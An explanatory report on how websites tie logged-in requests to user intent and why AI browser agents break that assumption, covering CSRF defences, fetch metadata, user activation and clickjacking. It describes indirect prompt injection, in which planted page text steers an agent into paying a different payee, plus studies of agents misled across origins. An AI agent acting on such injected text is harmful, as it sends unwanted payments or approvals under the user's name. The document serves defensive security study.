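# Tying logged-in web actions to what the user intended when an AI agent drives the browser

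## What a website knows about the person behind a request

A browser agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, reading pages, clicking, typing and moving from site to site in a web browser on a user's behalf. Many agents work in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to a bank, an email account or an employer's systems. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) describes one such product, which fills out forms "using your existing logins". According to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's help page for a competing product, an agent in the local browser can reach every site the user can, including those where the user has signed in.

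Websites therefore receive the agent's requests as if the user had sent them. This is convenient when the agent does what the user asked, but text on a web page can steer an agent into sending a payment order or an approval that the user never wanted, from the user's browser and under the user's name. Researchers and browser makers have proposed several remedies that aim at intent binding, which means tying a state-changing request and its details to what the user asked for or approved. A state-changing request is one that alters something at the website, such as a payment, a post or a grant of access.

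The gap is older than AI. It goes back to the way websites recognise their users at all.

### Sessions and cookies

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, does not connect one request to the next. Websites link requests with cookies, short pieces of text that a server sends to a browser and that the browser returns with later requests. A login cookie usually holds a session identifier, a random string with no meaning of its own. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the current draft of the cookie specification, gives a 16-character example.

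When a user first visits a bank's website, the server typically generates a random string, called a session identifier, and sends it to the browser in a cookie. After the user enters a password, the server links the string to that user's account. The browser then automatically attaches the string to its requests to the bank, and the server uses it to find the account and carry out each request. This logged-in state is called a session. Bingler and colleagues suggest two weeks as a reasonable life for a session identifier, and the New York Times once kept its readers logged in for more than a year, according to Zeller (2008), in *Popular Websites Vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks*.

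The lookup shows only that the request came from a browser that holds the right string, not that a person at that browser wanted the request. As Zeller and Felten (2008) write in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, websites "authenticate the web browser, not the user". They found the same gap in the other common ways of logging in, such as a password that the browser stores and resends, a certificate on the user's computer, or recognition by network address. In all of them, the proof of identity is sent with the request, whatever the user is doing at that moment. A site could in principle require an explicit act for every request, such as retyping the password, but Zeller and Felten rejected this because it would make websites too tiresome to use.

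### What one site may do to another

A browser holds sessions with many sites at once and runs code from all of them, so it has to keep them apart. It separates them by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. The scheme is the opening part (http, or its encrypted form https), the host is the name of the server, and the port is a number that selects a service on it. Two pages share an origin if all three parts match, even if their paths differ. A site's encrypted and unencrypted pages therefore have different origins. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) explains that if the origin left out the scheme, someone who tampered with an unencrypted page on its way through the network could use it to access the encrypted ones.

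The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin from reading or changing pages of another. For example, a script on a news site cannot read the bank balance open in the next tab. But a page may link to another site, submit a form to it or load a picture from it, and in each case the browser sends that site a request. *Same Origin Policy*, a wiki page of the W3C, the web's main standards body, explains that a ban on sending across origins would also ban hyperlinks between sites. Browsers restrict the kinds of requests a page can send this way, but they allow ordinary form submissions. A hostile page can therefore make the browser send a request to a bank, and although the page cannot read the bank's reply, an attacker who wants a payment hardly needs it.

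A single origin can also include content from many authors. Barth gives the example of a university that puts all its students' pages on one host, so they all share an origin. Similarly, the browser treats a shop's whole product page as the shop's, including reviews written by strangers.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the best-known account of what can go wrong here. It tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company whose customers shared time on its computers.

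Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. The staff then made it collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

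Much of Hardy's essay is about how hard it is to find the faulty part. The code for writing debugging output was correct when programmers created it, and became wrong when somebody granted the licence. Checking the file name does not help much. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, a few might have legitimate access to SYSX, and checking only for the billing file would leave the other sensitive files unprotected.

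Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the permissions of whichever customer ran it and others from its licence, and the system gave it no way to state which permission it was using for which file. "Confused deputy" now means a program that uses authority given by one party on a target chosen by another, without checking that the authority was meant for that target. The licence was a case of ambient authority, which is permission attached automatically to every request a program sends, regardless of who chose what the request asks for.

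Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two permissions. The compiler could then have tried to open the billing file with only the customer's authority, and the operating system would have refused. But some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and some permissions didn't involve files, so Tymshare had to keep extending the fix. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't pass one to the compiler.

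### Cross-site request forgery

Cookies work much as the compiler's licence did. Bingler and colleagues call them a form of ambient authority. The address in a request identifies what the server should act on, and the cookie supplies the permission. The browser adds the cookie automatically, so whoever chose the address doesn't need to have the cookie or know what is in it. Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits this by having one website make a user's browser send an unwanted request to another website where the user is logged in.

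Zeller and Felten found that such an attack could transfer money out of accounts at ING Direct, an American savings bank with about 4.1 million customers. A customer logs in to the bank and, with the session still open, visits a page that an attacker controls. The page makes the customer's browser send the bank the same series of requests that the customer's own clicks would send to make a transfer, with the attacker as the payee. The browser attaches the session cookie to each request, and the bank's server uses the cookie to find the customer's account and carries out the transfer.

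Encryption did not prevent this, because the requests came from the customer's own browser over its encrypted connection. The bank's confirmation step did not prevent it either, because pressing the confirm button only sent one more request, which the attacker's page could also forge. ING Direct has since fixed the flaw, which Zeller believed to be the first of its kind to allow a transfer of funds from a financial institution.

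Here the browser corresponds to the deputy, the session to the licence, and the attacker's page to the customer who typed in the name of the billing file. Websites now stop most of these forgeries, mainly by checking that a state-changing request came from one of their own pages.

### An agent in the browser

The user of a browser agent writes an instruction once, at the start, in ordinary language, and the agent then works in a loop that takes in new page content at every round. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes the steps. Supporting software converts the current page into a form the model can process. The model returns one or more actions, such as opening an address, clicking a button, typing into a field or finishing. The software carries these out in the browser, and the next round begins with whatever page is now on the screen. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*,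 describes the same loop with screenshots, repeated until the model returns no more actions.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in content that an agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. It is indirect because the attacker has no access to the agent itself. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it the primary new threat to browsers with built-in agents. The text can be on a malicious site, in third-party content embedded in a page, or in a user review. A review may appear on an honest website, where checking the page's origin would not reveal the attack.

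*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces prompt injection to how language models work. In SQL injection, a similar-looking problem, attackers slip database commands into the fields of a web form. Engineers solved it by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the user's task and the words on the page. David C therefore describes models as "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what a misled system can do, since a complete cure may never come. The argument rests on how current models are built and would not apply to a model with a real boundary between instructions and data, but nobody has such a model in a browser yet.

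Hardy's compiler had a fixed place for the file name, so a programmer could identify the value that came from the customer, but an agent's working text has no such place. OpenAI instructs developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission. The rule is sound, but it leaves open how a system that mixes screen content and user instructions in one stream of text can be relied on to follow it.

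An agent also undoes some of the separation between origins, because it can read a page on one site and then act on another, which the same-origin policy does not cover. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington paper, examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that in the least restrictive ones, a successful prompt injection lets a malicious site take content from other origins or forge the user's actions there.

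### Three questions about one payment

Suppose a user who is logged in at a bank asks a browser agent to pay a £40 electricity bill to a company the user names. Before paying, the agent reads a page where someone has placed text naming a different payee. The agent follows that text, fills in the bank's payment form with the other payee and £40, and submits it.

The bank might want to know whose session the request belongs to, which page produced it, and whether the user wanted this action with these details. The answers for this payment, and for some others the bank might see, are as follows.

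| What happened | Whose session? | Which page produced the request? | Did the user want it, with these details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pays the company by hand | The user's | The bank's | Yes |
| A hostile page forges a transfer | The user's | The attacker's | No |
| The agent pays the company | The user's | The bank's | Yes |
| The agent pays the payee from the injected text | The user's | The bank's | No |

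A forged transfer comes from the wrong page and the user didn't intend it, so a site can catch it by checking the page, without knowing the user's intent. That check can't separate an AI agent's intended payments from its unintended ones, because both come from the same session and the same form. Neither the cookie nor the page holds any information about whether the user wanted the payment.

The details in the third question matter as much as the action. The user wanted to pay exactly 40 pounds from this account, and only the payee is wrong. A check only on whether the user wanted to pay a bill would let the request through.

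Looser instructions make the question harder to answer. If the user had written only that the electricity bill needed paying, the agent would have had to take the payee from a web page. Hossen built a test around a similar task. The user asks an agent to complete the pending setup work for a billing system, and a page supplies the web address to which the service will send the account's future billing events. Registering an address is part of the job, but Hossen counts the registration as unauthorised because the user never chose where the data should go. People who delegate a job arguably usually mean to delegate such choices too, and most would be content with the result if the page were honest, but assuming this for the electricity bill would let whoever wrote the page choose the payee.

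## How tokens, cookies and request headers stop forged requests

Websites have four main defenses, all designed for human users, against requests forged by other sites. A site can put a secret value in its forms, check the headers that identify the page or origin a request came from, have the browser leave the login cookie off requests from other sites, or check a newer group of headers called fetch metadata.

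Headers are lines of information that a browser sends with each request. One is Cookie, and another, Host, contains the server's name. Every request also has a method. GET asks for a page or a file, while POST usually submits a form. The HTTP standard classes GET and a few other methods as "safe", meaning they should not change anything on the server. Sites have to accept many safe requests from elsewhere so that people can follow links to them, so the defences mostly apply to POST and the other unsafe methods. A bank that let a GET request move money would therefore lose much of the protection.

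### CSRF tokens

A CSRF token is a large random value that a server puts in its own forms and checks when the forms come back. In the most common version, the bank's server generates a token when the session begins, stores it with the session, and puts it in a hidden field of the payment form. When the user submits the form, the browser sends the token along with the payee and the amount, and the server compares it with the stored copy. If the token is missing or wrong, the server rejects the payment.

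The attacker chooses the payee and the amount, so a hostile page can fill in every field except the token. To get the token, it would have to read the bank's page, which the same-origin policy prevents. The browser doesn't add the token automatically the way it adds cookies. The cookie's ambient authority is therefore no longer enough, because whoever composes the request must also supply a secret.

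Bingler and colleagues suggest that site operators could take this further and put secrets in web addresses, which would then work much like Hardy's capabilities. They warn that this would not solve every problem, partly because addresses leak. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, recommends in its *Cross-Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet* that CSRF tokens be kept out of addresses, because browser histories and server logs record those addresses.

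OWASP gives two answers on how often to change the token. It first says that a new token for every request is more secure, because a thief has less time to use a stolen one. It adds that the browser's Back button may then return the user to a form with an expired token. Later it describes frequent changes as misguided, saying they harm the user's experience without adding much security.

A server that stores tokens has to keep a table of them, which can grow large on a busy site. The double-submit cookie avoids the table. The server sends the browser the same random value in a cookie and in the form, and when the form comes back it checks only that the two copies match. A hostile page can make the browser send the cookie, but it can't read the value to copy it into a form.

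Checking that a value in the form matches a cookie can fail because other parties can sometimes set the cookie. A server at blog.bank.example can set a cookie that the browser will also send to pay.bank.example, and so can an attacker who controls the user's network and impersonates an unencrypted page of the bank. The attacker sets the cookie to a chosen value and puts the same value in the forged form, so the two match.

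The signed double-submit cookie closes this gap by tying the value to the session. The server takes the session identifier *s*, a random value *r* and a secret key *k* that never leaves the server, and computes

token = HMAC(*k*; *s*, *r*) + "." + *r*

HMAC is a standard function that produces a short code from a message and a key. Only someone with the key can produce the code. When a form arrives, the server reads *r* from the token, takes *s* from the current session, recomputes the code and compares it with the one in the token. A planted token fails because the attacker has no code for this user's session.

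The signature works only if it covers the session identifier. Otherwise, as Valsorda points out in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, a 2025 review of the defences, an attacker could log in with their own account, receive a properly signed pair of values, and plant them in the victim's browser. A site can instead begin the cookie's name with "__Host-", because browsers accept such a cookie only over an encrypted connection from the same host that will receive it back.

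Tokens often fail in practice because developers make mistakes with them. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, examined NoForge, a tool that protected existing websites by adding a token to every link and form as the page left the server. It also added the token to links to other websites, so anyone who posted a link to their own site on a discussion forum would have received the token of each user who clicked it. NoForge also missed forms that a page's scripts built inside the browser, as Gmail's did. Developers can avoid these faults by adding tokens by hand, but they then have to remember every form. Valsorda considers this work the main drawback of tokens.

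Developers most often forget to protect the login form, since there is no session to attach a token to before login. Barth and colleagues showed that this form needs a token too. In an attack they named login CSRF, a hostile page submits the login form with the attacker's own name and password, which logs the user in to the attacker's account. They describe a dishonest merchant whose customer chooses to pay with PayPal. The merchant's page logs the customer in to the merchant's PayPal account, and the customer, without noticing, adds a credit card to it. A site can prevent this by opening a temporary session before login and attaching a token to it.

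A correct token shows that whoever composed the request had access to a form the site issued for this session. Unless the token has leaked, the request normally came from the site's own page in the user's browser.

### The Referer and Origin headers

A site can also check the Referer header (the misspelling is part of the standard), where the browser reports the address of the page a request came from. The server can compare that address with the site's own. This check requires no changes to the forms and also covers the login form.

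Some requests, however, have no Referer header. Lenient checking accepts them. Barth and colleagues found this policy on Facebook's login form, where it gave no real protection because a hostile page can make the browser omit the header. Strict checking rejects requests without the header, which also blocks honest users whose browser or network removes it.

To find out how many users that would be, Barth and colleagues spent $100 on advertisements on each of two networks in April 2008. Over four days browsers displayed the advertisements 283,945 times, and each display sent requests to the researchers' servers over both encrypted and unencrypted connections, within one domain and between two. The Referer was missing or wrong for roughly 3 to 11 per cent of browsers over unencrypted connections, but for only 0.05 to 0.22 per cent over encrypted ones.

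The gap suggests that network equipment was removing the header, because such equipment can usually alter only unencrypted traffic. Browsers also make the referring address available to scripts on the page, and that copy was missing less often than the header, which also points to removal on the network. The likely motive was privacy. A Referer can reveal the search that led someone to a site or the name of a confidential page on a company's internal network, and it was missing more often on requests between domains, where it reveals more.

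Barth and colleagues concluded that encrypted sites could already use strict Referer checks. For the longer term, they proposed a new header, Origin, containing only the origin of the page that made the request. Nobody would have much reason to remove it, since it leaves out the sensitive part of the address and browsers would send it only with POST requests.

The Origin header design also dealt with missing headers. A browser that supports Origin always sends it with a POST, and writes "null" if it cannot or will not name the source, so an attacker can't make a request from a new browser look like one from an old browser that never sent the header. Implementing the design took eight lines of code in WebKit, the engine of the Safari browser, and three lines of rules in a server firewall. *The HTTP Origin Header* (Barth, 2009) proposed it as an internet standard. According to Valsorda, only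 some browsers from before 2020 fail to send the header with POST requests.

The check can be hard to apply because a server can't always determine its own origin. Many sites put an intermediary, or proxy, in front of their servers, and the proxy may change the Host header. Host also leaves out the scheme, so a server that relies on it can't tell the site's encrypted pages from unencrypted ones that an attacker on the network could fake.

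A legitimate request can have an Origin header of "null", for example because of a page's privacy settings. OWASP reports that many sites accept "null" to avoid losing the 1 or 2 per cent of traffic that has no usable source. Attackers can exploit this, so Valsorda argues that a server must treat "null" as a request from another origin. That seems right for a bank, because having to retry a refused payment is less harmful than losing money to a forged one.

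A correct Origin header shows which origin a request came from, but a page at that origin may contain material from strangers. Barth and colleagues considered someone who can post an image on an honest forum. That person chooses the image's address, and every reader's browser sends a GET request to it from the forum's page. They proposed requiring POST for every state-changing request, since an image can't trigger a POST.

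### SameSite cookies

With tokens and header checks, the server has to recognise a forged request that arrives with a valid cookie. The SameSite attribute instead makes the browser withhold the cookie, so the request arrives without a session. The site sets the attribute to one of three values when it issues the cookie.

With Strict, the browser sends the cookie only with requests that it classes as coming from the same site. With Lax, it also sends the cookie when the user arrives from another site by a top-level navigation (one that changes the address of the whole tab, usually because the user followed a link), as long as the request method is safe. With None, it sends the cookie wherever the request came from, but it accepts this setting only for cookies restricted to encrypted connections.

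Setting the session cookie's SameSite attribute to Strict or Lax stops an ordinary forged POST. The browser sends the payment form without the cookie, so the bank treats it as coming from a visitor who has not logged in.

Strict can inconvenience users who follow links from other sites. Bingler and colleagues describe a user who clicks a link in web-based email to a project on another site. The user is logged in there, but the browser leaves out the Strict cookie, so the site returns a "page not found" error. They suggest using two cookies, one that lets the user read and a Strict one that the site requires for changes. OWASP considers Strict alone suitable for banks, which have no reason to let other sites link to their payment pages.

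Many cookies have no SameSite attribute. Under the specification, browsers treat these cookies as Lax, except that for a short time after a cookie is created, they may also send it with a top-level POST navigation from another site. Bingler and colleagues give two minutes as a reasonable limit. The exception exists for compatibility, mainly with single sign-on, in which a user logs in to one site through an account at another and the second site has to send the user back.

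OWASP and Valsorda disagree about how far browsers follow the Lax default. OWASP reports that Chrome adopted it in 2020 and that Firefox and Edge followed. Valsorda writes that the rollout "has mostly failed due to widespread breakage" and that current browser defaults do not protect against CSRF. The disagreement matters mainly for sites whose developers never considered the SameSite attribute, because a site that sets it does not depend on the default.

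A site is also broader than an origin because it includes every host under one registered domain. For example, https://app.example.com and https://marketing.example.com are different origins but belong to the same site. A company that guards its payment pages closely may still leave an old marketing blog unattended for years. If an attacker takes over that blog, requests from it to the main application carry even the application's Strict cookies.

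Browsers also differ on whether the HTTP and HTTPS versions of a host are the same site. Chrome has treated them as separate sites since 2020, but Valsorda found that Firefox and Safari never adopted the change for SameSite cookies. In those browsers, an attacker on the network can impersonate the HTTP version and send requests that count as same-site.

Specialists have also confused site with origin. In December 2024, Patrick O'Doherty discovered that gorilla/csrf, a popular library written to prevent these forgeries, accepted forged requests from other hosts in the same domain. Valsorda explains that forged requests could have been sent from a company's blog to its administration pages.

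Lax also allows the cookie on any GET request that changes the tab's address, so it can't protect a site that changes something in response to a GET. OWASP calls this the most common way SameSite defences fail. Bingler and colleagues add that an attacker can produce requests that count as same-site by opening a new window or using the browser's page-preloading feature.

Even with SameSite=Strict cookies, the server should return an error when a user follows a link from another site to a sensitive page. The browser leaves the cookie out of that first request, but if the page loads, its requests for images and data come from the site's own page and do carry the cookie.

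Bingler and colleagues advise sites to keep their other defences alongside SameSite. OWASP allows SameSite "on its own" under five conditions, but one is that the site also checks the Origin or Referer header, so SameSite is not the only defence even then.

In December 2025 the IESG, the body that approves internet standards, announced in its notice *Protocol Action* (2025) that it had approved the specification as a Proposed Standard. In May 2026 van Kesteren and Hofmann circulated a draft replacement for the specification under the same name.

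### Fetch metadata

Browsers now also send headers that describe the circumstances of a request directly. These are the fetch metadata headers, and a page's scripts cannot set or change them. The most useful against forgery is Sec-Fetch-Site, which has four possible values:

- **same-origin**: the request came from a page with the same origin as its target.
- **same-site**: it came from another origin within the same site.
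- **cross-site**: it came from a different site.
- **none**: no page caused it, for example because the user typed the address or opened a bookmark.

Sec-Fetch-Mode gives the type of request. It is "navigate" when the browser is loading a page, while values such as "cors" and "no-cors" cover requests from scripts and for parts of a page. Sec-Fetch-Dest indicates how the browser will use the reply, with values such as "document" for a page in a tab, "iframe" for a page inside another page, "image" and "script". It is "empty" when a script asks for data with no fixed use. A fourth header, Sec-Fetch-User, indicates whether the user triggered a navigation.

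Valsorda worked out a rule for servers that uses Sec-Fetch-Site first and falls back on Origin. The programming language Go has included it since version 1.25, released in August 2025, under the name CrossOriginProtection. The server goes through these steps and stops at the first that settles the matter:

1. Allow the request if its method is GET, HEAD or OPTIONS, which are all safe.
2. Allow it if its Origin is on the site's own list of trusted origins.
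3. If Sec-Fetch-Site is present, allow "same-origin" and "none", and reject anything else.
4. If Sec-Fetch-Site and Origin are both missing, allow the request.
5. Otherwise, allow it only if the host and port in Origin match the Host header.

Step 3 does most of the work. It also rejects "same-site", so the neglected marketing blog can't attack the main application.

Step 4 allows requests that carry neither header. Valsorda reasons that every browser since 2020 sends at least one of the two with the kind of request being checked, so a request with neither came from some other kind of program, which would not normally attach a user's cookies to a request someone else composed. OWASP is more cautious and recommends that sensitive pages reject requests without fetch metadata, because proxies sometimes remove headers. A proxy that removed both headers would let a forged request through at step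 4, so the safer choice depends on how well a site's operators know their network.

Step 5, which is for older browsers, ignores the scheme (HTTP or HTTPS) because the Host header doesn't include it. This leaves browsers from before 2023 open to forged requests from the unencrypted version of a site. Operators can largely prevent these by instructing browsers to use only encrypted connections. Sites with single sign-on also need a narrow exception to the rule, since some of their genuine requests come from elsewhere.

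Sites that also want to restrict GET requests can use Sec-Fetch-Mode and Sec-Fetch-Dest, which the rule does not use. In *Protect your resources from web attacks with Fetch Metadata*, Weichselbaum recommends a "Resource Isolation Policy", under which a site refuses to serve its files and data to other sites' pages. The site must still let people follow links to it, so in OWASP's version the server accepts a GET request from another site if Sec-Fetch-Mode is "navigate", unless Sec-Fetch-Dest shows that a page is trying to embed the result as an object. Such a policy also helps against attacks that extract information from a site without changing anything there.

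All major browsers have sent fetch metadata headers since March 2023, and OWASP puts coverage at more than 98 per cent of users worldwide. Browsers send these headers only to encrypted sites and to servers on the user's own computer. OWASP notes that pages loaded in advance can produce header values that don't match the eventual visit. It requires an Origin check as a fallback.

Some developers have dropped tokens to save work. Willison (2026) replaced them with a Sec-Fetch-Site check in Datasette, a tool for publishing data, after finding them "something of a pain to work with". *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, from MDN, a widely used reference for web developers, presents tokens and fetch metadata as alternative primary defences.

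### A forged payment and a genuine one

Suppose a user logs in to a bank at https://bank.example and uses the bank's form to pay an electricity company £40. Later, while still logged in, the user visits https://prizes.example, where a hostile page submits a form to the same address at the bank, with the attacker as payee. The bank receives the following:

| Part of the request | Forged, from prizes.example | Genuine, from the bank's form |
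|---|---|---|
| Method and path | POST /transfer | POST /transfer |
| Host | bank.example | bank.example |
| Payee and amount | The attacker, £40 | The electricity company, £40 |
| Session cookie set to None | Present | Present |
| Session cookie set to Lax or Strict | Absent | Present |
| CSRF token | Missing or wrong | Matches the session |
| Origin | https://prizes.example | https://bank.example |
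| Referer | https://prizes.example/ | https://bank.example/pay |
| Sec-Fetch-Site | cross-site | same-origin |
| Sec-Fetch-Mode | navigate | navigate |
| Sec-Fetch-Dest | document | document |

Sec-Fetch-Mode and Sec-Fetch-Dest are the same for both requests, because in each case the browser submits a form and loads the resulting page. The payee differs, but the bank can't tell from a name whom the user meant to pay. It can distinguish the requests only by the token, the Lax or Strict cookie, Origin, Referer and Sec-Fetch-Site, all of which depend on which page sent the request.

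The bank then takes the page as a sign of what the user wanted. OWASP makes this inference explicit when it describes the return of a token as "proving user intent". GCVE's *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the standard definition of the flaw as a failure to verify sufficiently that the user intentionally provided a request, and links almost 15,000 recorded vulnerabilities to it. None of the four defences directly verifies that the user intended the request.

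When a person is using the browser, a request from the right page usually reflects what the user wanted. A well-built payment page sends a transfer only after someone, normally the account holder, has entered a payee and pressed a button. But the right page can still send a request that nobody wanted. Mozilla's engineers recognised this when they designed their version of the Origin header, and gave the example of a legitimate site that forwards visitors to any address it receives. In clickjacking, the user presses a real button on the bank's page without knowing it is there. OWASP also warns that cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs a script inside the bank's page, can defeat all of these defences.

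Client-side CSRF uses the site's own scripts, so the attacker needs no foreign script. Some pages have scripts that read part of the web address and use it to determine which request to send. An attacker sends the user a link to the genuine site with a chosen value in that part. When the page opens, the site's script sends the request the attacker selected and adds the correct token, and the browser attaches even a Strict cookie. Origin and Sec-Fetch-Site are also correct because the request comes from the site's page. OWASP describes this as the confused deputy again and recommends fixing the script by keeping outside values from determining the request, checking them strictly where that is impossible, or limiting the script to a fixed list of safe requests.

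## How browsers and login devices test for a present human

In client-side CSRF, a bank's own page sends the bank a request that nobody chose to make. Checking which page sent the request can't catch this, so browsers and websites also look for signs that a person is present. Some checks, such as looking at the browser's record of recent clicks, need no extra action from the user. Others interrupt the user to ask for a password, a touch or a fingerprint. Most of these checks show only that somebody was there, but a few also display the payee and the amount to that person.

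### User activation

User activation is the browser's record that a page has recently received a click, tap or key press. Browsers keep it mainly to stop pages from annoying users. For example, according to *User interaction*, a chapter of WHATWG's HTML standard, a page may open pop-ups or make a phone vibrate only if someone is using the page or has used it before.

For each window, the browser stores the time *t* of the latest qualifying input. The window has sticky activation if

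now ≥ *t*

and transient activation if

*t* ≤ now < *t* + *d*

where *d* is a constant that the browser maker chooses. Sticky activation means that the user has interacted with the page at some point, and transient activation means that they did so just now. WHATWG expects *d* to be a few seconds at most, so that the user can connect the click with what the page does next. Before the first click *t* is plus infinity, and the window has neither kind.

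Some features also use up the activation. *The User Activation API*, from WebKit, the project that develops Safari's engine, describes a page that opens the share menu and then tries to open a new window after the same click. The second call fails because the browser has set *t*, the time of the last activation, to minus infinity. This ends transient activation until the next click but leaves sticky activation in place.

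Activation spreads between frames, which are pages embedded in other pages. A click in a frame also activates every page that contains the frame, even pages from other origins. For example, if a bank embeds another company's chat window, the bank's page gets transient activation even if the user clicks only in the chat. When a feature uses up the activation, the browser clears it for all frames at once, so a hostile page can't get several pop-ups from one click by nesting frames.

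According to MDN's *Sticky activation*, moving the mouse, turning its wheel, pressing Escape or using a browser shortcut does not activate a window, because people do these things without meaning to interact with the page.

The event's isTrusted flag must also be true. The browser sets this flag to true if it generated the event itself and false if a script on the page did. If a script calls a button's click() method, the button works, but the browser marks the event as untrusted and doesn't record any activation.

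Activation controls access to certain browser features and has no effect on most requests. A script can submit a payment form without a click, as hostile pages do in CSRF. A bank could add its own check, because scripts in all the major browsers have been able to read the activation state since November 2023, according to Web Platform DX's *User activation*, a page that tracks browser support. But the state would be the same whether the user clicked the payment button or the cookie notice, and it includes nothing about the payee.

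### Sec-Fetch-User

The browser reports user activation to the server only for navigation requests, which load a page, as when someone follows a link or submits an ordinary form. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025), a Working Draft, specifies that the browser adds the header `Sec-Fetch-User: ?1` to a navigation request triggered by user activation and omits it if there was no activation.

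Many sites send payments from a script in the background, and those requests never carry Sec-Fetch-User, even when the user has just pressed the pay button. The draft leaves open the possibility of extending the header to other kinds of request if developers show a use for it and agree on what activation would mean for each kind. For now, a bank can require the header only if its payment form loads a new page.

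A hostile page can also obtain the Sec-Fetch-User header easily. When a visitor clicks anything on the page, the click counts as user activation, and a forged form that the page submits in the next few seconds can carry the value "?1". The server must also check Sec-Fetch-Site to detect that the click happened on another site.

W3C's draft also says servers can reasonably trust requests with a Sec-Fetch-Site value of "none", which no web page triggered, because they "somehow represent a user's direct intent". It says that the underlying definition is poor and that browsers will probably classify some interactions differently. It doesn't mention AI agents, which can also open an address directly.

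The draft covers browser extensions, and some agents are extensions. If an extension has permission to access a site, its requests there may carry the value "same-origin". W3C suggests that browsers also give those requests a distinctive Origin header so that servers can recognise them. This advice covers only requests that the extension makes itself, so it does not apply when the extension clicks the bank's button and the bank's page makes the request.

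### Clickjacking

In clickjacking, an attacker gets a person to click a genuine button that the person can't see or doesn't recognise. The attacker's page loads a bank's page in a transparent frame placed over something harmless, such as a button to start a video. When the user tries to start the video, they click the bank's button instead.

The resulting request comes from the bank's own page, so it passes every check on its source. The browser also records user activation because a person clicked, even though that person was mistaken about what the click would do.

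Sites prevent this by restricting who may frame their pages. With the older X-Frame-Options header, a site can forbid all framing or allow it only for pages of its own origin. The newer frame-ancestors rule, part of the Content-Security-Policy header, lets the site list the origins that may frame the page. The browser then refuses to display the page in any other frame. A Lax or Strict session cookie helps too, because a bank page framed by another site then loads without the user's login.

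A misled browser agent resembles clickjacking more than CSRF. In CSRF, the attacker's page sends the request, which the bank can detect. In clickjacking, as with a misled agent, the attacker tricks the user or agent into clicking the real button, so the bank's own page sends the request.

Framing restrictions don't work as well for agents. They stop an attacker from disguising the page, so a person who sees the bank's button can be expected to know what it does. The restrictions don't check what the user wanted. An attacker who misleads an agent with text doesn't need a frame, because the agent can read the text in one tab and press the bank's button in another, where the page looks exactly as the bank designed it.

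Agents can also fall for clickjacking. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, examined OpenAI's Operator and several other agents. Many such agents plan from a single screenshot and don't look again before acting, so the page can change before they click. They also don't verify that a button does what its label suggests. Jones and colleagues point out that a misdirected click is still a valid action, and that the systems receiving it can't reliably distinguish an agent's click from the user's.

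### Clicks sent by software

The HTML standard ties activation to "a user interaction" but doesn't specify whether an agent's click counts as one. Its only provision for automation is an optional command that lets testing software use up a window's activation. Browser makers therefore have to decide for themselves how to treat their agents' input, and most of their decisions have to be read from source code.

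In Chromium, the open-source project on which Google Chrome is built, the file *tool_utils.cc* (2025) contains the routine that made clicks for the built-in agent in version 139. The routine creates a mouse press and a mouse release with timestamps 50 milliseconds apart, then passes each to the function that handles mouse input for the page, instead of calling the button's click() method. A comment in the file proposes adding an actual delay between the two "to simulate natural click".

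One test in Chromium's test file for the same agent checks that the page registers a mouse movement, a press, a release and a click, in that order, and that the button's own code runs (Chromium, 2025). Another confirms that the browser has no record of user interaction before the agent clicks and has one afterwards.

Neither file mentions isTrusted or user activation by name. The agent's clicks seem very likely to be trusted and to activate the page, since the browser generates them and handles them as mouse input. But this is an inference from the code, and Google could change the behaviour in any release.

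Other agents send input in different ways. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) distinguishes agents built into a browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, from those that control an ordinary browser from outside, such as Browser Use. The outside agents work through automation tools such as Playwright or the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface for debugging and controlling Chrome. The browser normally marks mouse events sent through that protocol as trusted because it generates them itself. An agent that calls click() from a script in the page produces untrusted events. An extension can use either method, depending on its permissions. Closed products such as Comet have no public code to check.

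A site that rejected untrusted clicks would stop some agents and let others through depending on how their developers built them, regardless of what their users wanted. Sites can also read the navigator.webdriver property, which browsers set to true under the browser automation standard while automation software controls them. The property was designed for testing tools, whose users have no reason to hide the automation, and agents don't always use the modes that set it.

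Browsers accept clicks made without a mouse or finger because people with disabilities rely on software that turns speech or a head movement into a click. Under the HTML standard, browsers should let people operate buttons by keyboard or voice, and must produce a click event when they do. isTrusted can therefore show only that an event came through the browser's own input system. Before agents, a person nearly always produced that input. Iqbal argues that user activation, the address bar and the web's other protections were built for a person who looks at the pages and does the clicking, and that browser agents break this assumption.

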